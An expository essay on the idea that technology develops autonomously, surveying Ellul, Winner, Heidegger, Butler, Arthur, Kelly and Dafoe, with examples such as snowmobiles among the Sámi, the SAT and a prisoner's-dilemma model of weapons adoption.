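# Technology as a self-directing system: the argument, the medieval test and the case of AI

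## What it means to say that technology has a life of its own

Autonomous technology is the idea that machines and technical methods develop along a course of their own, and that people adapt to them instead of directing them. Writers have held versions of it since the early nineteenth century, and not all of them disliked machines. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the theme in political thought, found it among physicists, economists and biologists. Werner Heisenberg, looking back on his part in quantum physics, wrote that the spread of technical civilization had "gone far beyond any control through human forces". The biologist René Dubos made the more cautious claim that technology could not escape human control in theory but was following a largely independent course in practice.

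Whether the idea is true matters partly because it affects who can be blamed for harm. Albert Speer, who ran armaments production for Hitler, offered runaway technology in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejects the excuse, but he was struck by how willingly Speer's European and American readers accepted it. The same question now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing actions and using software tools.

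The word "technology" is part of the trouble. Winner notes that Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts, but by 1961 the definition had grown to the totality of means by which a people provides itself with material goods. Such a broad word makes it easy to say that "technology" demands or forbids something, as if it were a single thing that could do so. Philosophers use the term "reification" for this mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing that acts.

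### Tools, machines and systems

A hammer is a tool. It does nothing until somebody swings it, and the person swinging decides on every blow.

Water or steam drives a power loom through a fixed sequence of movements, while a weaver starts it, watches it and mends broken threads. In a passage of the *Politics* that Winner discusses, Aristotle says that masters could do without slaves only if each instrument did its own work, as if a shuttle could weave by itself. The power loom comes close to that, but a person still chooses the cloth and can stop the machine.

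An electricity grid is a technological system that includes people. Andrew Ede's textbook history, *Technology and Society*, argues that the ancient Egyptians could have built a light bulb, which is a simple physical object, but that it would have been useless to them without a generating plant, a delivery network and workers to maintain both. In the 1950s the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon went further and denied that hammers and knives are technological objects at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he reserved the term for machines whose operation helps maintain the conditions they need to keep running, and which engineers link into larger ensembles. A grid fits this description well because many power stations need current from it before they can start.

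A person using a hammer clearly controls it. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, observes that it is far less clear who guides a large system, because there is no direct link between one user's will and what the system does. In a power grid, for example, millions of people flick switches, operators balance the load, companies decide what to build and regulators set the rules. Swer adds that philosophers who regard technology as a neutral instrument tend to study single artefacts, while those who regard it as a force in its own right tend to study systems. Their disagreement therefore comes partly from studying different things.

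### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that technology has a life of its own are making at least one of three claims, but they seldom say which. *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (van de Poel, 2020) separates two of them. The first, which this report calls self-directing development, is that technology develops by its own laws, with little or no room for human choice. The second, forced adaptation, is that technology's impact on society is deterministic, so that once a technology exists, people and institutions must reshape themselves to fit it. AI adds a third claim, independent operation, which is that a device or program selects its own actions while it runs, without step-by-step human instruction.

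The car shows that a technology can force people to adapt to it without operating independently. An ordinary car of the 1960s went only where the driver steered it, yet by then a family in many American suburbs could hardly manage without one. Shops had moved to the edge of town, bus companies had cut routes as their riders left, and builders had put up houses at distances that few people would walk. Someone who disliked cars still had to buy one to get to work. This forced adaptation does not establish self-directing development, since people voted to fund the roads and wrote the zoning rules, and so may well have chosen the car-dependent suburb, even if the family living there did not.

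Other combinations are possible too. A chess program selects its own moves, but people who do not play chess can ignore it. Invention might follow a fixed path without forcing anyone to adapt, because people do not take up everything that inventors produce. Ede points out that many inventions were not adopted although they were technically better in some respects than their competitors.

Heisenberg's remark conflates these claims. He argued that nations which cultivated science and engineering became dominant, so other nations had to take them up whatever their traditions. This is forced adaptation, driven by rivalry between states. He then concluded that the whole process had passed beyond human control. That is a much larger claim and needs its own argument, because rivals can sometimes agree on limits.

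### Human agency and what could compete with it

Human agency is the capacity of people, alone or through institutions, to choose ends and act on them effectively. Companies, regulators and governments make most of the important decisions about technology, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ethics of individual action as inadequate for the subject. A city council, for example, can sometimes move a motorway when a commuter can't. One person's feeling of helplessness in front of a system is therefore weak evidence that people in general have lost control of it.

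A technology can compete with agency by narrowing people's options. The suburban family keeps its own purposes, such as getting to work and seeing friends, but has only one practical way left to pursue them, even though nobody has threatened it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related suggestion by the political theorist Jamie Susskind that digital technologies may replace some coercion with force, since software can remove an option where a law would threaten a penalty for choosing it.

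People do not always lose agency when technology takes over their decisions. A driver who lets a navigation program plan the route still picks the destination and can ignore the directions, and has probably gained agency, since more places are now easy to reach. The loss begins when the driver can no longer check or overrule the program's choice. This counts against a view that Winner finds in the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, that any increase in the self-government of technique brings an equal decrease in human self-government.

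Technology would compete most sharply with the people using it if it pursued ends other than theirs. Recommender systems, which pick what users of a social media or shopping site see next, partly fit this description, since the aims behind their choices often remain opaque to the users, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But if the aim is to keep people watching, it is normally the company's aim, and the contest is between customers and a business. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy whom Winner quotes, made the general objection: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." His objection covers every case in which the purpose can be traced to a person or an organization, but not that of a device working towards an end that neither its user nor its maker had chosen.

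### A neutral instrument or a driving force

On the instrumental view, tools are neutral means to ends that their users choose. Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the usual example of a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for a starving one but is itself neither good nor bad. Winner lists two beliefs that usually accompany this view: people know best what they themselves have made, and what they make stays under their firm control. He doubts both under modern conditions. Most people understand very little of the equipment their lives depend on, and specialists understand mainly their own part of it.

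Few philosophers of technology still defend the view that technology is neutral. Joseph Pitt does, arguing that technological products are dead matter and so contain nothing that could bear a value. The majority reply that designers make things for a purpose, and that an object built for one purpose serves others badly or not at all. A staircase keeps out wheelchair users, whatever the architect felt about them. This is a good reply to the claim of neutrality, but it does little to support the view that technology directs itself, because an architect drew the staircase and could have drawn a ramp.

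Technological determinism is a family of views which hold that technology is a main cause of social change and that society does little to shape technology. Van de Poel collects everyday remarks that express this idea, such as that progress is inevitable, that nobody can un-invent anything, and that we will have to adapt. Optimists make these remarks as often as pessimists. Both groups think people have no choice about the process, but they disagree about whether it will lead to prosperity or ruin.

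Determinism can be strict or loose. The political scientist Bruce Bimber set out the strict sense, in which the present state of technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future course of social change. Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever believed this. Most writers whom critics label determinists make a looser claim, that technology shapes, limits or settles what a society can become. The usual quotation is from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that the machine alone produces the social order or that the whole organization of production does, including ownership.

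The loose version is easy to accept when it concerns what people are physically able to do. Powered flight, as Ede says, was impossible until engines were light enough, and there could be no aviation industry until there was powered flight. The loose version is much less convincing about how people behave. One popular argument holds that Gutenberg's press led to modern democracy, because voters in a large country cannot discuss issues or judge candidates without mass communication, which printing supplied. Ede replies that some of the most powerful totalitarian regimes also arose after printing. The press was therefore at most a necessary condition, and a determinist has to explain what else decided which societies with presses became democracies. In 1967 the economist Robert Heilbroner offered a compromise, confining determinism to a historical period in which technical change was unrestrained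 and the agencies able to guide it were still rudimentary. On his account determinism is true only of some societies, and stronger institutions could make it false of those too.

### Why an unforeseen effect is not self-direction

People can choose a technology without knowing everything that will come of it, so unexpected consequences do not show that nobody was in control. Much of the popular case for runaway technology consists of such consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes technological development as the result of human choices, although not always the intended result.

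The mechanical ventilator is a clear case of a technology having a large effect without directing anything. Doctors wanted a machine that would keep patients breathing, and hardly anyone building ventilators would have been thinking about the definition of death. Ventilators also kept patients breathing who had no brain activity and no chance of recovery, and the older signs of death no longer settled whether such patients were alive. Medicine and the law had to adapt, and people argued about the problem until they settled on a new definition, brain death.

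Better evidence of self-direction would be a development that continued unchanged after people had understood its effects and tried to change it. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma of control: early in a technology's life people can still change it but cannot predict its consequences, and by the time they know the consequences it is too deeply embedded to change easily. Failure to change it at that later stage may be a sign of self-direction, but it may equally come from investors and developers protecting their interests in what they have built. Van de Poel therefore classes both unforeseen effects and resistance to change separately, as part of the co-evolution of technology and society, in which neither fully determines the other.

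### Golems, monsters and tools of tools

The fear is much older than the theory. In the Jewish legend of the golem, a figure made of mud comes to life to protect the Jews of Prague and then escapes its maker's control. Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor who surveys such myths in Palladium Magazine, writes that the golem does its intended job and can be stopped, while the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) does no good at all. That judgment is harsh, since the creature turns violent only after its maker and everyone else have rejected it. Both are stories of independent operation. The worry changed with the coming of industry. Thomas Carlyle, in his essay "Signs of the Times" (1829), admired the new machinery but feared that his contemporaries were coming to believe only in physical things, and Henry David Thoreau complained in *Walden* (1854) that men had become the tools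 of their tools. Both describe forced adaptation, in which people alter themselves to suit machines that still obey them. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) expresses the fear of self-directing development, through a country that bans machines in case they go on improving until they replace mankind.

### Four explanations

Suppose a town has come to depend on the car, though few of its residents remember deciding on it. One explanation, held by Ellul and, with reservations, by Winner, is that technology is an autonomous system. Each technical solution creates problems that require another, as when more cars need wider roads, and nobody stands outside the process with the power to stop it. A second explanation is selection through competition. Towns that rejected the car lost shops and residents to towns that accepted it, so the towns still thriving are the car-friendly ones. A third is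 human choice, and its proponents look for the officials who paid for the roads and the firms that profited from them. A fourth is momentum, in which the choice is open at first but alternatives gradually become harder to adopt as money, skills and institutions build up around the car.

These accounts can overlap, but they differ on when the town could have done otherwise. If the system is autonomous, it never could have. If competition decided, the town could have refused only together with its rivals. If people chose, those with enough power could have chosen differently at any time. If momentum is the cause, they could have done so easily in the early years but only with great difficulty afterwards.

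## Ellul and Winner: technology as a system that nobody steers

The fullest case for technology as an autonomous system comes from Jacques Ellul, a professor at the University of Bordeaux. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) argued that efficient methods were taking over work, government, war and private life in every industrial country, and that nobody was directing the process. The French edition attracted little notice. An English translation followed in 1964, after Aldous Huxley recommended the book to an American research centre. Winner later based much of his own argument on Ellul's.

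### What Ellul means by technique

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" at a given stage of development, in any field. Technique includes machines, but a filing system, an advertising campaign and a method of teaching children to read also count if someone has worked them out systematically and keeps improving them based on their results. Ellul thinks technique began with machines, but methods of organizing people now matter more.

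In Ellul's account, until the eighteenth century efficiency was one reason among several for choosing a method, and a person could often do without the method altogether. A Roman could leave for the countryside and live as a hermit, and the empire could do little about it. Ellul believes this freedom has gone, because modern technique has five traits that earlier techniques lacked: automatism, self-augmentation, unity, universality and autonomy.

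### How one trait leads to the next

Ellul uses "automatism" to mean that once people have measured two methods and found that one gives better results, there is nothing left to decide, just as nobody decides whether four is greater than three. He gives the example of surgery, where an operation that used to be impossible becomes part of medicine once surgeons can perform it, and nobody first chooses whether it should exist. He often writes as if technique itself did the selecting, which critics call reification, but the argument also works if people do the selecting. Much of the pressure to select the better method can come from rivalry, as when a politician who relies on flair faces an opponent with a disciplined party method of the kind Lenin developed, and must copy it or lose.

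People keep adopting whatever works best, so methods accumulate and each one makes others possible, a process called self-augmentation. The internal-combustion engine led to both the car and the submarine. Operational research, the mathematical study of decisions, began as an aid to military planners and soon spread to other organizations. Techniques also create problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul describes how kitchen garbage-disposal units wash food waste into rivers, where bacteria need large amounts of oxygen to break it down. Engineers then have to find a way to put oxygen into the rivers.

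Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. Technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and it tends to grow geometrically, that is, by a constant multiple in each period. He expects such growth because techniques combine. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of pairs. This is slower than geometric growth. Each new technique doubles the total only if one counts combinations of every size. Most combinations are useless, however, and somebody has to pay to try them, so one cannot infer how many will work from how many are possible.

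Individual inventors matter less and less in this process. Ellul argues that when enough small improvements have piled up, almost anyone with the right training can take the next step, so the same invention appears in several countries at once. He points out that by 1939 atomic research had reached nearly the same stage in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France.

Ellul argues that techniques depend on one another and form a whole, a trait he calls monism, or unity, so people cannot keep the good parts and discard the rest. In one of his examples, police forces develop better methods of surveillance to catch criminals, but they can be sure of catching them only by watching everyone, so they end up doing that without any tyrant ordering it. He makes the same argument about atomic energy. A bomb was much simpler to build than a power station, and engineers who wanted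 the power station had to solve the bomb's problems first. *Ellul and Technique*, an overview of his thought, draws the moral conclusion that learning to use one technique rightly matters little, since its meaning depends on all the others. But Ellul makes a large concession to human choice when he admits that governments at war paid for the atomic research and turned it towards a bomb, and that the research would have stopped without their money.

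A connected body of methods then spreads into every activity and every country, which Ellul calls universality. Propaganda is his clearest example. He says a government facing skilled propaganda cannot rely on education or religion to protect its citizens and has to answer with propaganda of its own.

Technique becomes autonomous when efficient methods cover everything, because no outside standard then has any force against them. Ellul says that even a moral conversion among technicians would change nothing, because they would merely stop being good technicians. Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry on autonomous technology explains that autonomy sums up the other four traits, since politics, economics and morals no longer guide technical change and must now adapt to it. Ellul describes a blind process with no goal, in which each state of technique causes the next, so his theory requires neither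 a conspiracy nor a machine with a mind.

In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul moved autonomy from last place among the traits to first. He also included a section on the absence of feedback. A thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm, but he thought the technological system had no comparable way of correcting itself when it did damage.

Each step in this chain is plausible in a mild form. People often adopt the more efficient method, inventions lead to other inventions, and it is hard to have aviation without air traffic control. But the conclusion needs much stronger versions of these steps. If people sometimes turn down the efficient method, or keep one technique without the others that usually come with it, then outside standards still have some influence.

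### Heidegger and the world as stock

Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher who published in the same year as Ellul, made a different claim. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he distinguished technology from its essence, which he called Enframing. In his account, Enframing is the way things appear to modern people, as "standing-reserve", or stock waiting for use, and he insists that it is nothing like a machine. A forester sees a wood as timber, and an energy company sees a river as megawatts. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), an introductory essay, observes that people treat even holidays this way, as a chance to "recharge our batteries" so that they can work harder when they get back.

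Ellul's theory is about the methods people adopt, while Heidegger's is about how they see the world before they adopt any. A town could reject a dam and still see its river as a resource, for example for tourism. *The Question Concerning Technology* describes modern technology as "no merely human doing" because, on this view, nobody decided to start seeing the world as a supply of materials. A scientist who treats nature as an object of research is already responding to a way of seeing that he did not invent.

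Heidegger also doubts that trying harder to control technology will help. He says the will to mastery becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. But people who seek this mastery assume that technology is only a means, and he asks what would happen to the will to master it if it were more than that.

People can share a way of seeing that nobody chose and still decide which dams to build, so none of this shows that technology develops by its own laws. Heidegger does suggest why the efficient option might come to look like the only sensible one. Ellul attributes that mostly to measurement and enthusiasm for progress.

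### Drift, imperatives and changed ends

Winner's argument is more cautious than Ellul's and easier to test, because he breaks the loss of control into several processes that a historian could look for in a particular case.

Drift is the accumulation of effects that nobody planned. Winner takes his most detailed example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (Sámi) of Finland, reindeer herders who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. A schoolteacher had brought the first one for fishing trips. Herders chose to buy snowmobiles because they could then complete the annual roundup in a single operation, and they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. The reindeer, which had been fairly tame, went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because stampeding from the machines strained pregnant females. Families who could not afford a snowmobile and its upkeep sold their animals and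 left herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became an unequal one.

Unforeseen effects do not show that technology directs itself, as the ventilator case made clear. Winner adds that modern societies have more or less agreed not to look ahead. Planners seldom try to prevent side effects, because they expect some to be useful, and anyone who asks in advance what an invention will do seems to be against progress. He calls this attitude a "voluntary determinism". It also causes trouble for democratic politics, in which people are supposed to organize to defend their interests. A group may not know that an invention threatens it until the harm has happened, and by then it can do little more than ask for compensation.

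Many devices work only after people have rearranged the surroundings, and Winner calls this requirement the technological imperative. When surgeons learned to transplant hearts, they created a shortage of hearts for transplant. During the industrial revolution, steam engines and textile machines needed coal and iron, the mines and ironworks needed more steam power, and moving all these goods required railways. Winner notes that people come to feel such requirements as moral duties. In a country that heats and lights its homes with electricity, someone who opposes new power stations can easily sound malicious or mad.

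People have to meet the requirement only while they want the result and keep using the same means to get it. Winner himself compares having a technology to having a child, which also brings obligations that nobody fully foresaw. Parents of a newborn have few choices about the next few months, but that doesn't mean they had no choice about becoming parents.

Reverse adaptation is Winner's term for changing ends to suit the available means. One of his examples is the speed-reading course. People have read books for pleasure, for argument and for reflection, but a course that promises more words per minute treats reading as taking in information, because that is what its methods can increase. Institutions do the same on a larger scale. A general wish to talk to distant friends becomes a need for telephone service, and then a need to maintain and extend a national telephone network.

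Complexity makes this harder to reverse. Winner writes that hardly anyone has access to a large technological process from the first idea to the final result. Most people encounter only one part of it, usually as consumers who enjoy the product but had no say in its goals or design. He calls this "utilization" and reserves "use" for cases in which someone picks the goal, chooses the tool, operates it and judges the outcome.

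### One institution, step by step

American college entrance tests, which Winner discusses briefly, can illustrate all four processes. Universities want to compare applicants from thousands of schools, and a multiple-choice test that a computer can score is a cheap way to do so. Teachers and pupils soon learn what earns marks on the test. Winner reports that many pupils spent most of their last year of high school practising for it. The universities wanted only a way to rank applicants, but by drift they acquired influence over what schools taught.

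The test also has requirements. Every question needs an answer that a pupil can give by pencilling in a square, and every pupil has to sit the test under the same conditions for about four hours. Scores mean less if schools teach very different material, so schools are under pressure to become more alike, which is an example of the technological imperative.

Schools had meant to teach pupils to write, but the computer could not score writing, so the test left it out. This led to reverse adaptation, because a school that neglects writing to raise its scores has changed its purpose to fit a measuring instrument. By the 1970s there was serious concern that pupils' basic writing skills were getting worse.

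At this point it is hard to find anyone in charge. Winner quotes an official of the testing organization, who had heard from teachers that schools would not value writing unless the College Board required it. The teachers looked to the Board to act, the Board could say it was providing what universities needed, and a university could say it needed some common measure. Each position is reasonable, but together they produced a result that none of the parties wanted.

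Yet the official knew what was wrong and which organization could fix it. In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT, its main admissions test, and in 2016 it made the essay optional. People could change the system's direction, but they were slow to do it and later partly reversed the change.

### Why Winner says "semiautonomous"

Winner's position leaves room for cases like this. In 1977 he rejected the picture of technology as a car that drives itself. He wrote that somebody is at the wheel, but that the relation between driver and car is not what people expect from their experience with simple tools. He also accepted that markets influence which inventions appear. According to Son, Winner later called technology only semiautonomous and criticized Ellul for ignoring human agency.

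In Winner's view, people let technology get out of control by overlooking its political side. A decision about how to score a test or where to put a power station can shape people's lives as much as a law does, but the public rarely debates it in the same way. This neglect can be reversed, so Winner, as Son reports, proposes technologies that can be changed later and that give the public more say. Winner still agrees with Ellul that nobody firmly controls the origins and results of technological choices taken as a whole.

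Winner's view is better supported because it can explain both the snowmobile, where people lost control of the outcome, and the SAT essay, where they recovered some of it. But the term "semiautonomous" leaves unclear how much control people still have in any given case, which only a study of that case can determine.

### Does "efficiency decides" predict anything?

Ellul's central claim is that the most efficient method wins. This is informative only if people can tell which method is most efficient before it wins, and his own examples make that difficult. Industrialists concentrated production in enormous plants and later tried to break some of them up, and Ellul counts both decisions as the pursuit of efficiency. He also counts managers as pursuing efficiency when they abandon a high-output system for one that produces less per head but more steadily. If enlarging a plant and dividing it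 are both efficient, nothing a firm does could count against the theory. Son remarks that the exact meaning of efficiency is often unclear.

The comparison with three and four hides this problem. Four is greater than three whatever anyone wants, but a manager must decide what to count before ranking two methods by number. If one method gives more output and the other fewer injuries, the manager cannot determine by calculation how many injuries an extra tonne is worth.

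The theory does better when someone fixes the measure of efficiency in advance. For instance, one could predict that among haulage firms with similar routes and loads, those with the lowest cost per tonne will drive out the others within twenty years. This might well be true, but it concerns competition in one market and would not show that efficiency also governs politics and morals.

Some of Ellul's other statements are specific enough to check, and the results are mixed. He was right that inventors often reach the same point independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases give some support to the idea that technology directs its own development, since they suggest that existing knowledge limits what can come next. However, they provide little evidence about whether people must then adopt the invention.

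Ellul has so far been wrong about capitalism. He knew that firms bought patents for new machines in order to leave them unused, and he concluded that capitalism could not keep pace with invention and that automatism would crush it. But capitalism survived, while the Soviet Union, whose supporters claimed that it gave technical progress free play, collapsed in 1991. The unused patents are also a problem for his argument, because an owner who shelves a better machine to protect his profits has made a choice.

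The law that technical progress is irreversible is also harder to test than it looks, because Ellul applies it to techniques as a whole and not to any particular one. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003, but a defender of the law could reply that aviation in general continued to advance. Son defends the theory similarly, arguing that the history of a single device is irrelevant because the theory is about the system. A claim about a whole system is legitimate, but its defenders need to say what a change of direction in that system would look like. Otherwise, they can dismiss every refusal of a technology as a minor variation.

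### A social fact that people can resist

Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in a foreword to the American edition. He said that he was describing a collective fact and did not deny that individuals had some freedom. He compared himself to a doctor who forecasts the probable course of a disease, knowing that the patient may recover unexpectedly or die of something else. He also named three developments that could prove him wrong: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, and a determination among growing numbers of people to assert their freedom and change the course of events. Without something of this kind, he expected things to go as he had described.

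This is his best reply, but it concedes a lot. A forecast of what will happen if people do not resist is compatible with their being able to resist, and Winner could accept it. The reply also fits badly with the closing chapter of the book's English edition, *The Technological Society* (1964), where Ellul writes of the coming technical world that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He also rejects the usual remedies there. Technicians propose further machines, among them "thinking machines", to help people cope with the technical world they already live in, which he regards as more of the same. Humanists propose new purposes for technology, which he calls a pious hope with no chance of influencing it.

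The two passages are easier to reconcile if resistance has to begin outside official plans for managing technology. In the foreword, Ellul asks each person to look for ways to resist at work and in social, religious and family life. He says the first act of freedom is to recognize how much is already determined. Son reports that Ellul later recommended an "ethics of non-power", which means choosing not to do everything technology makes possible.

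Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, restates much of this for the age of smartphones and AI in *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" is even broader than Ellul's technique, since it includes money and state power as well as technology. He too recommends that individuals limit the devices they accept. Winner's criticism of Ellul also applies to him. If technology got out of hand because people left political decisions to others, households acting separately cannot take those decisions back. A family that gives up smartphones may be happier, but its bank and its children's school will probably still assume it has them. Ellul would have expected this, since he held that individual acts had, for the present, no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms.

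## Selection and competition: how a direction can arise that nobody chose

Many small decisions can add up to a direction that none of the people making them intended. Charles Darwin explained a similar process in nature. Animals and plants vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and over many generations a species changes without anyone planning it. Several writers have applied this reasoning to technology. If they are right, technology can have a direction without having a will, and there is no need to write as if technique itself did the selecting, as Ellul often did.

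### Butler's machines

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Writing as "Cellarius" less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he proposed that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best and abandon the others. The pocket watch, for example, had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thought it might one day replace clocks entirely.

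Butler was more worried about what happens to the people who do the selecting. Every improvement serves somebody's purpose, but more and more people spend their lives tending or developing machines. He expected people to end up like horses and dogs, well treated but no longer in charge. Machines could not yet reproduce, but he thought people might well give them that ability because it was in people's interest. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and Butler says that anyone who calls this impossible has admitted that our servitude has already begun.

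The letter is partly a joke. Butler developed the argument in his novel *Erewhon*, where *The Book of the Machines* presents it as the work of a local philosopher. The philosopher argues that nobody who saw the earth as a hot, cooling ball would have believed that consciousness could arise on it, so nobody should rule it out for machines. But the strongest part of his case does not require conscious machines. Machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them, and anyone who stops adopting better machines falls behind those who continue. To critics who say that machines need people in order to reproduce, he replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee.

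Butler described adaptation forced by rivalry. He did not show that the rivalry is too strong for people to restrain, and in his novel the Erewhonians do restrain it by law.

### Inventions made from earlier inventions

Selection needs a supply of variants. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. A jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and engineers had worked with all three before anyone flew a jet. Each new device can become a component of later ones.

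Arthur and a colleague, Wolfgang Polak, tested this in a computer simulation. Their program started with one very simple logic circuit, joined circuits together at random, and kept any combination that met one of a list of needs. Each circuit it kept could then be used as a part in later ones. The program eventually produced quite complicated circuits, including one that could add two eight-digit binary numbers. These depended on simpler circuits that had been useful along the way, and they did not appear when the experimenters removed the intermediate needs from the list.

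So technology can become more complex without a planner. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs that determined which circuits survived. In an economy, those needs come from consumers, firms and governments. Arthur himself compared technology to a coral reef, which builds itself only through the activity of small animals. He thought that if history were rerun, people would probably arrive at a similar set of technologies, but in a different order and at different times. Such differences can matter a great deal, because a country that gets nuclear weapons before its enemy is in a very different position from one that gets them afterwards.

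### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, makes the larger claim that technology as a whole has demands of its own. In *What technology wants*, Kelly (2010) uses the word "technium" for this interconnected system, in which he includes culture, art and social institutions. In an online essay, he admits that the technium cannot maintain or reproduce itself without people, and compares it to a small child, which makes demands while depending on its parents. His evidence for these demands is a feedback loop. Technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure to consume, which leads to more technology, and people must then make still more to keep it all running.

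The loop may well exist, but it does not amount to an agenda. A savings account has no goals, yet it also grows faster the more money it holds.

Kelly also argues that technology follows much the same course wherever it develops. People on separate continents invented the blowgun and the abacus independently, and at least two dozen inventors came up with the light bulb. He believes that biological evolution also has a built-in direction, towards complexity and specialization among other things, and that technology continues it. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, attacked this belief in the *New York Times* and on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010). In Coyne's view, evolution depends heavily on accidents. If a meteorite hadn't wiped out the dinosaurs, mammals might have remained marginal and humans might never have appeared. Living things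 have become more complex on average, but the first organisms were so simple that almost any change would have made them more complex. Most organisms are still microbes, and fleas and tapeworms have become simpler than their ancestors. Much the same argument could apply to technology. The first tools were sticks and stones, so the greater complexity of later ones is weak evidence of an inner drive.

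Coyne also thinks Kelly has protected his theory from refutation. Kelly claims that the "conceptual essence" of an invention is inevitable, but not its particular form. With a loose enough definition of essence, almost any history would fit the theory.

Coyne grants that biologists still disagree about how far evolution would repeat itself. *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, a blog review of the book, explains why examples of convergence cannot settle such a question. Possible designs can be pictured as places on a map, where higher ground means a better design. If the map has only one hill, everyone who keeps climbing will meet at the top. If it has many, people who start near one another will still meet on the nearest hill, and they may wrongly conclude that it is the only one. Inventors who have read the same books could make this mistake, because they start very near one another.

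These objections apply to the claim that evolution has a built-in goal, but not to Butler's argument, because selection can push steadily in one direction as long as conditions stay the same.

### How a small advantage takes over a market

Suppose that 1% of weaving firms use a new loom and 99% use an old one. Firms with the new loom earn slightly more, expand slightly faster and go bankrupt slightly less often, so the ratio of new-loom firms to old-loom firms grows by 10% a year. After *t* years the ratio is (1/99) × 1.1^*t*. Half the firms use the new loom when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years.

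Hardly anyone would notice the change for a long time, because the new loom's share is still below 3% after ten years and only about 9% after twenty-four. It then climbs quickly, to 31% after forty years and 75% after sixty. The owners were trying to stay in business, and none of them was trying to replace the old loom across the industry.

The result depends on the size of the advantage. If the odds grow by only 1% a year, the new loom needs more than 460 years to reach half the market, and something else will almost certainly change in that time. A tax on the new loom, or a safety law that makes it expensive to run, could also make the odds fall each year, so a legislature can settle which loom wins without telling any firm what to buy. The new loom can also win without being better for weavers or for people who wear the cloth, for example because it lets owners pay lower wages.

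### Markets and armies as selectors

Heilbroner argued in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), with qualifications, that technology develops in a fixed sequence and imposes a particular kind of society. He cited simultaneous inventions and the absence of great leaps as evidence of a sequence. For example, nobody builds a hydroelectric plant before learning to handle simpler sources of power. Building a machine requires both knowledge and craftsmen who can make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a device turned by steam in the first century, but James Watt's engine needed cylinders more accurate than any ancient metalworker could have bored. Heilbroner argued that technology also shapes society because, for example, a steam-driven mill requires a different mix of skills and different supervision from a hand-mill.

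Selection also explains why Heilbroner limited his determinism to one period of history. In a market economy, firms adopt an improvement because market prices make it profitable, so technical change spreads without anyone deciding that society should have it. The people it affects experience it as an impersonal force, especially in the nineteenth century, when governments that believed in laissez-faire did little to soften the consequences. But laissez-faire was a policy, and governments later dropped much of it.

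In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rehabilitate "technological determinism", which had become a term of abuse. He separated the claim that technology directs its own development from the claim that it forces people to adapt, and noted that both come in stronger and weaker forms.

Dafoe then argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, the most important being scale. Historians who follow one design for ten years usually find engineers, managers and customers arguing over options that are still open. If they instead compare continents over a thousand years, they mainly see the societies that survived, which have a good deal in common.

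Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern through military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and security, and those that neglect useful technologies grow poor, lose wars or copy their rivals before either happens. Competition therefore holds development to a narrow range of paths. Dafoe presents this as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which anything that favors some technologies over others counts as selection. Social shaping is another case, in which groups of people choose among technologies.

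The general theory is so broad that it explains little until somebody specifies what does the selecting and how strongly. The narrower thesis is more useful because it implies that people have more freedom where no rival can punish them, so it should apply better to artillery than to musical instruments.

### Restraint that nobody can afford alone

Competition can also produce an outcome that all the competitors dislike. Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a new weapon. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets. Higher numbers are better.

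| | B restrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by adopting and only 3 by restraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and only 1 by restraining. Whatever B does, A does better by adopting, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore adopt and get 2, though each would have preferred the 3 it would have got if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state has made its best reply to the other, though an outsider might say that the weapon had forced itself on them.

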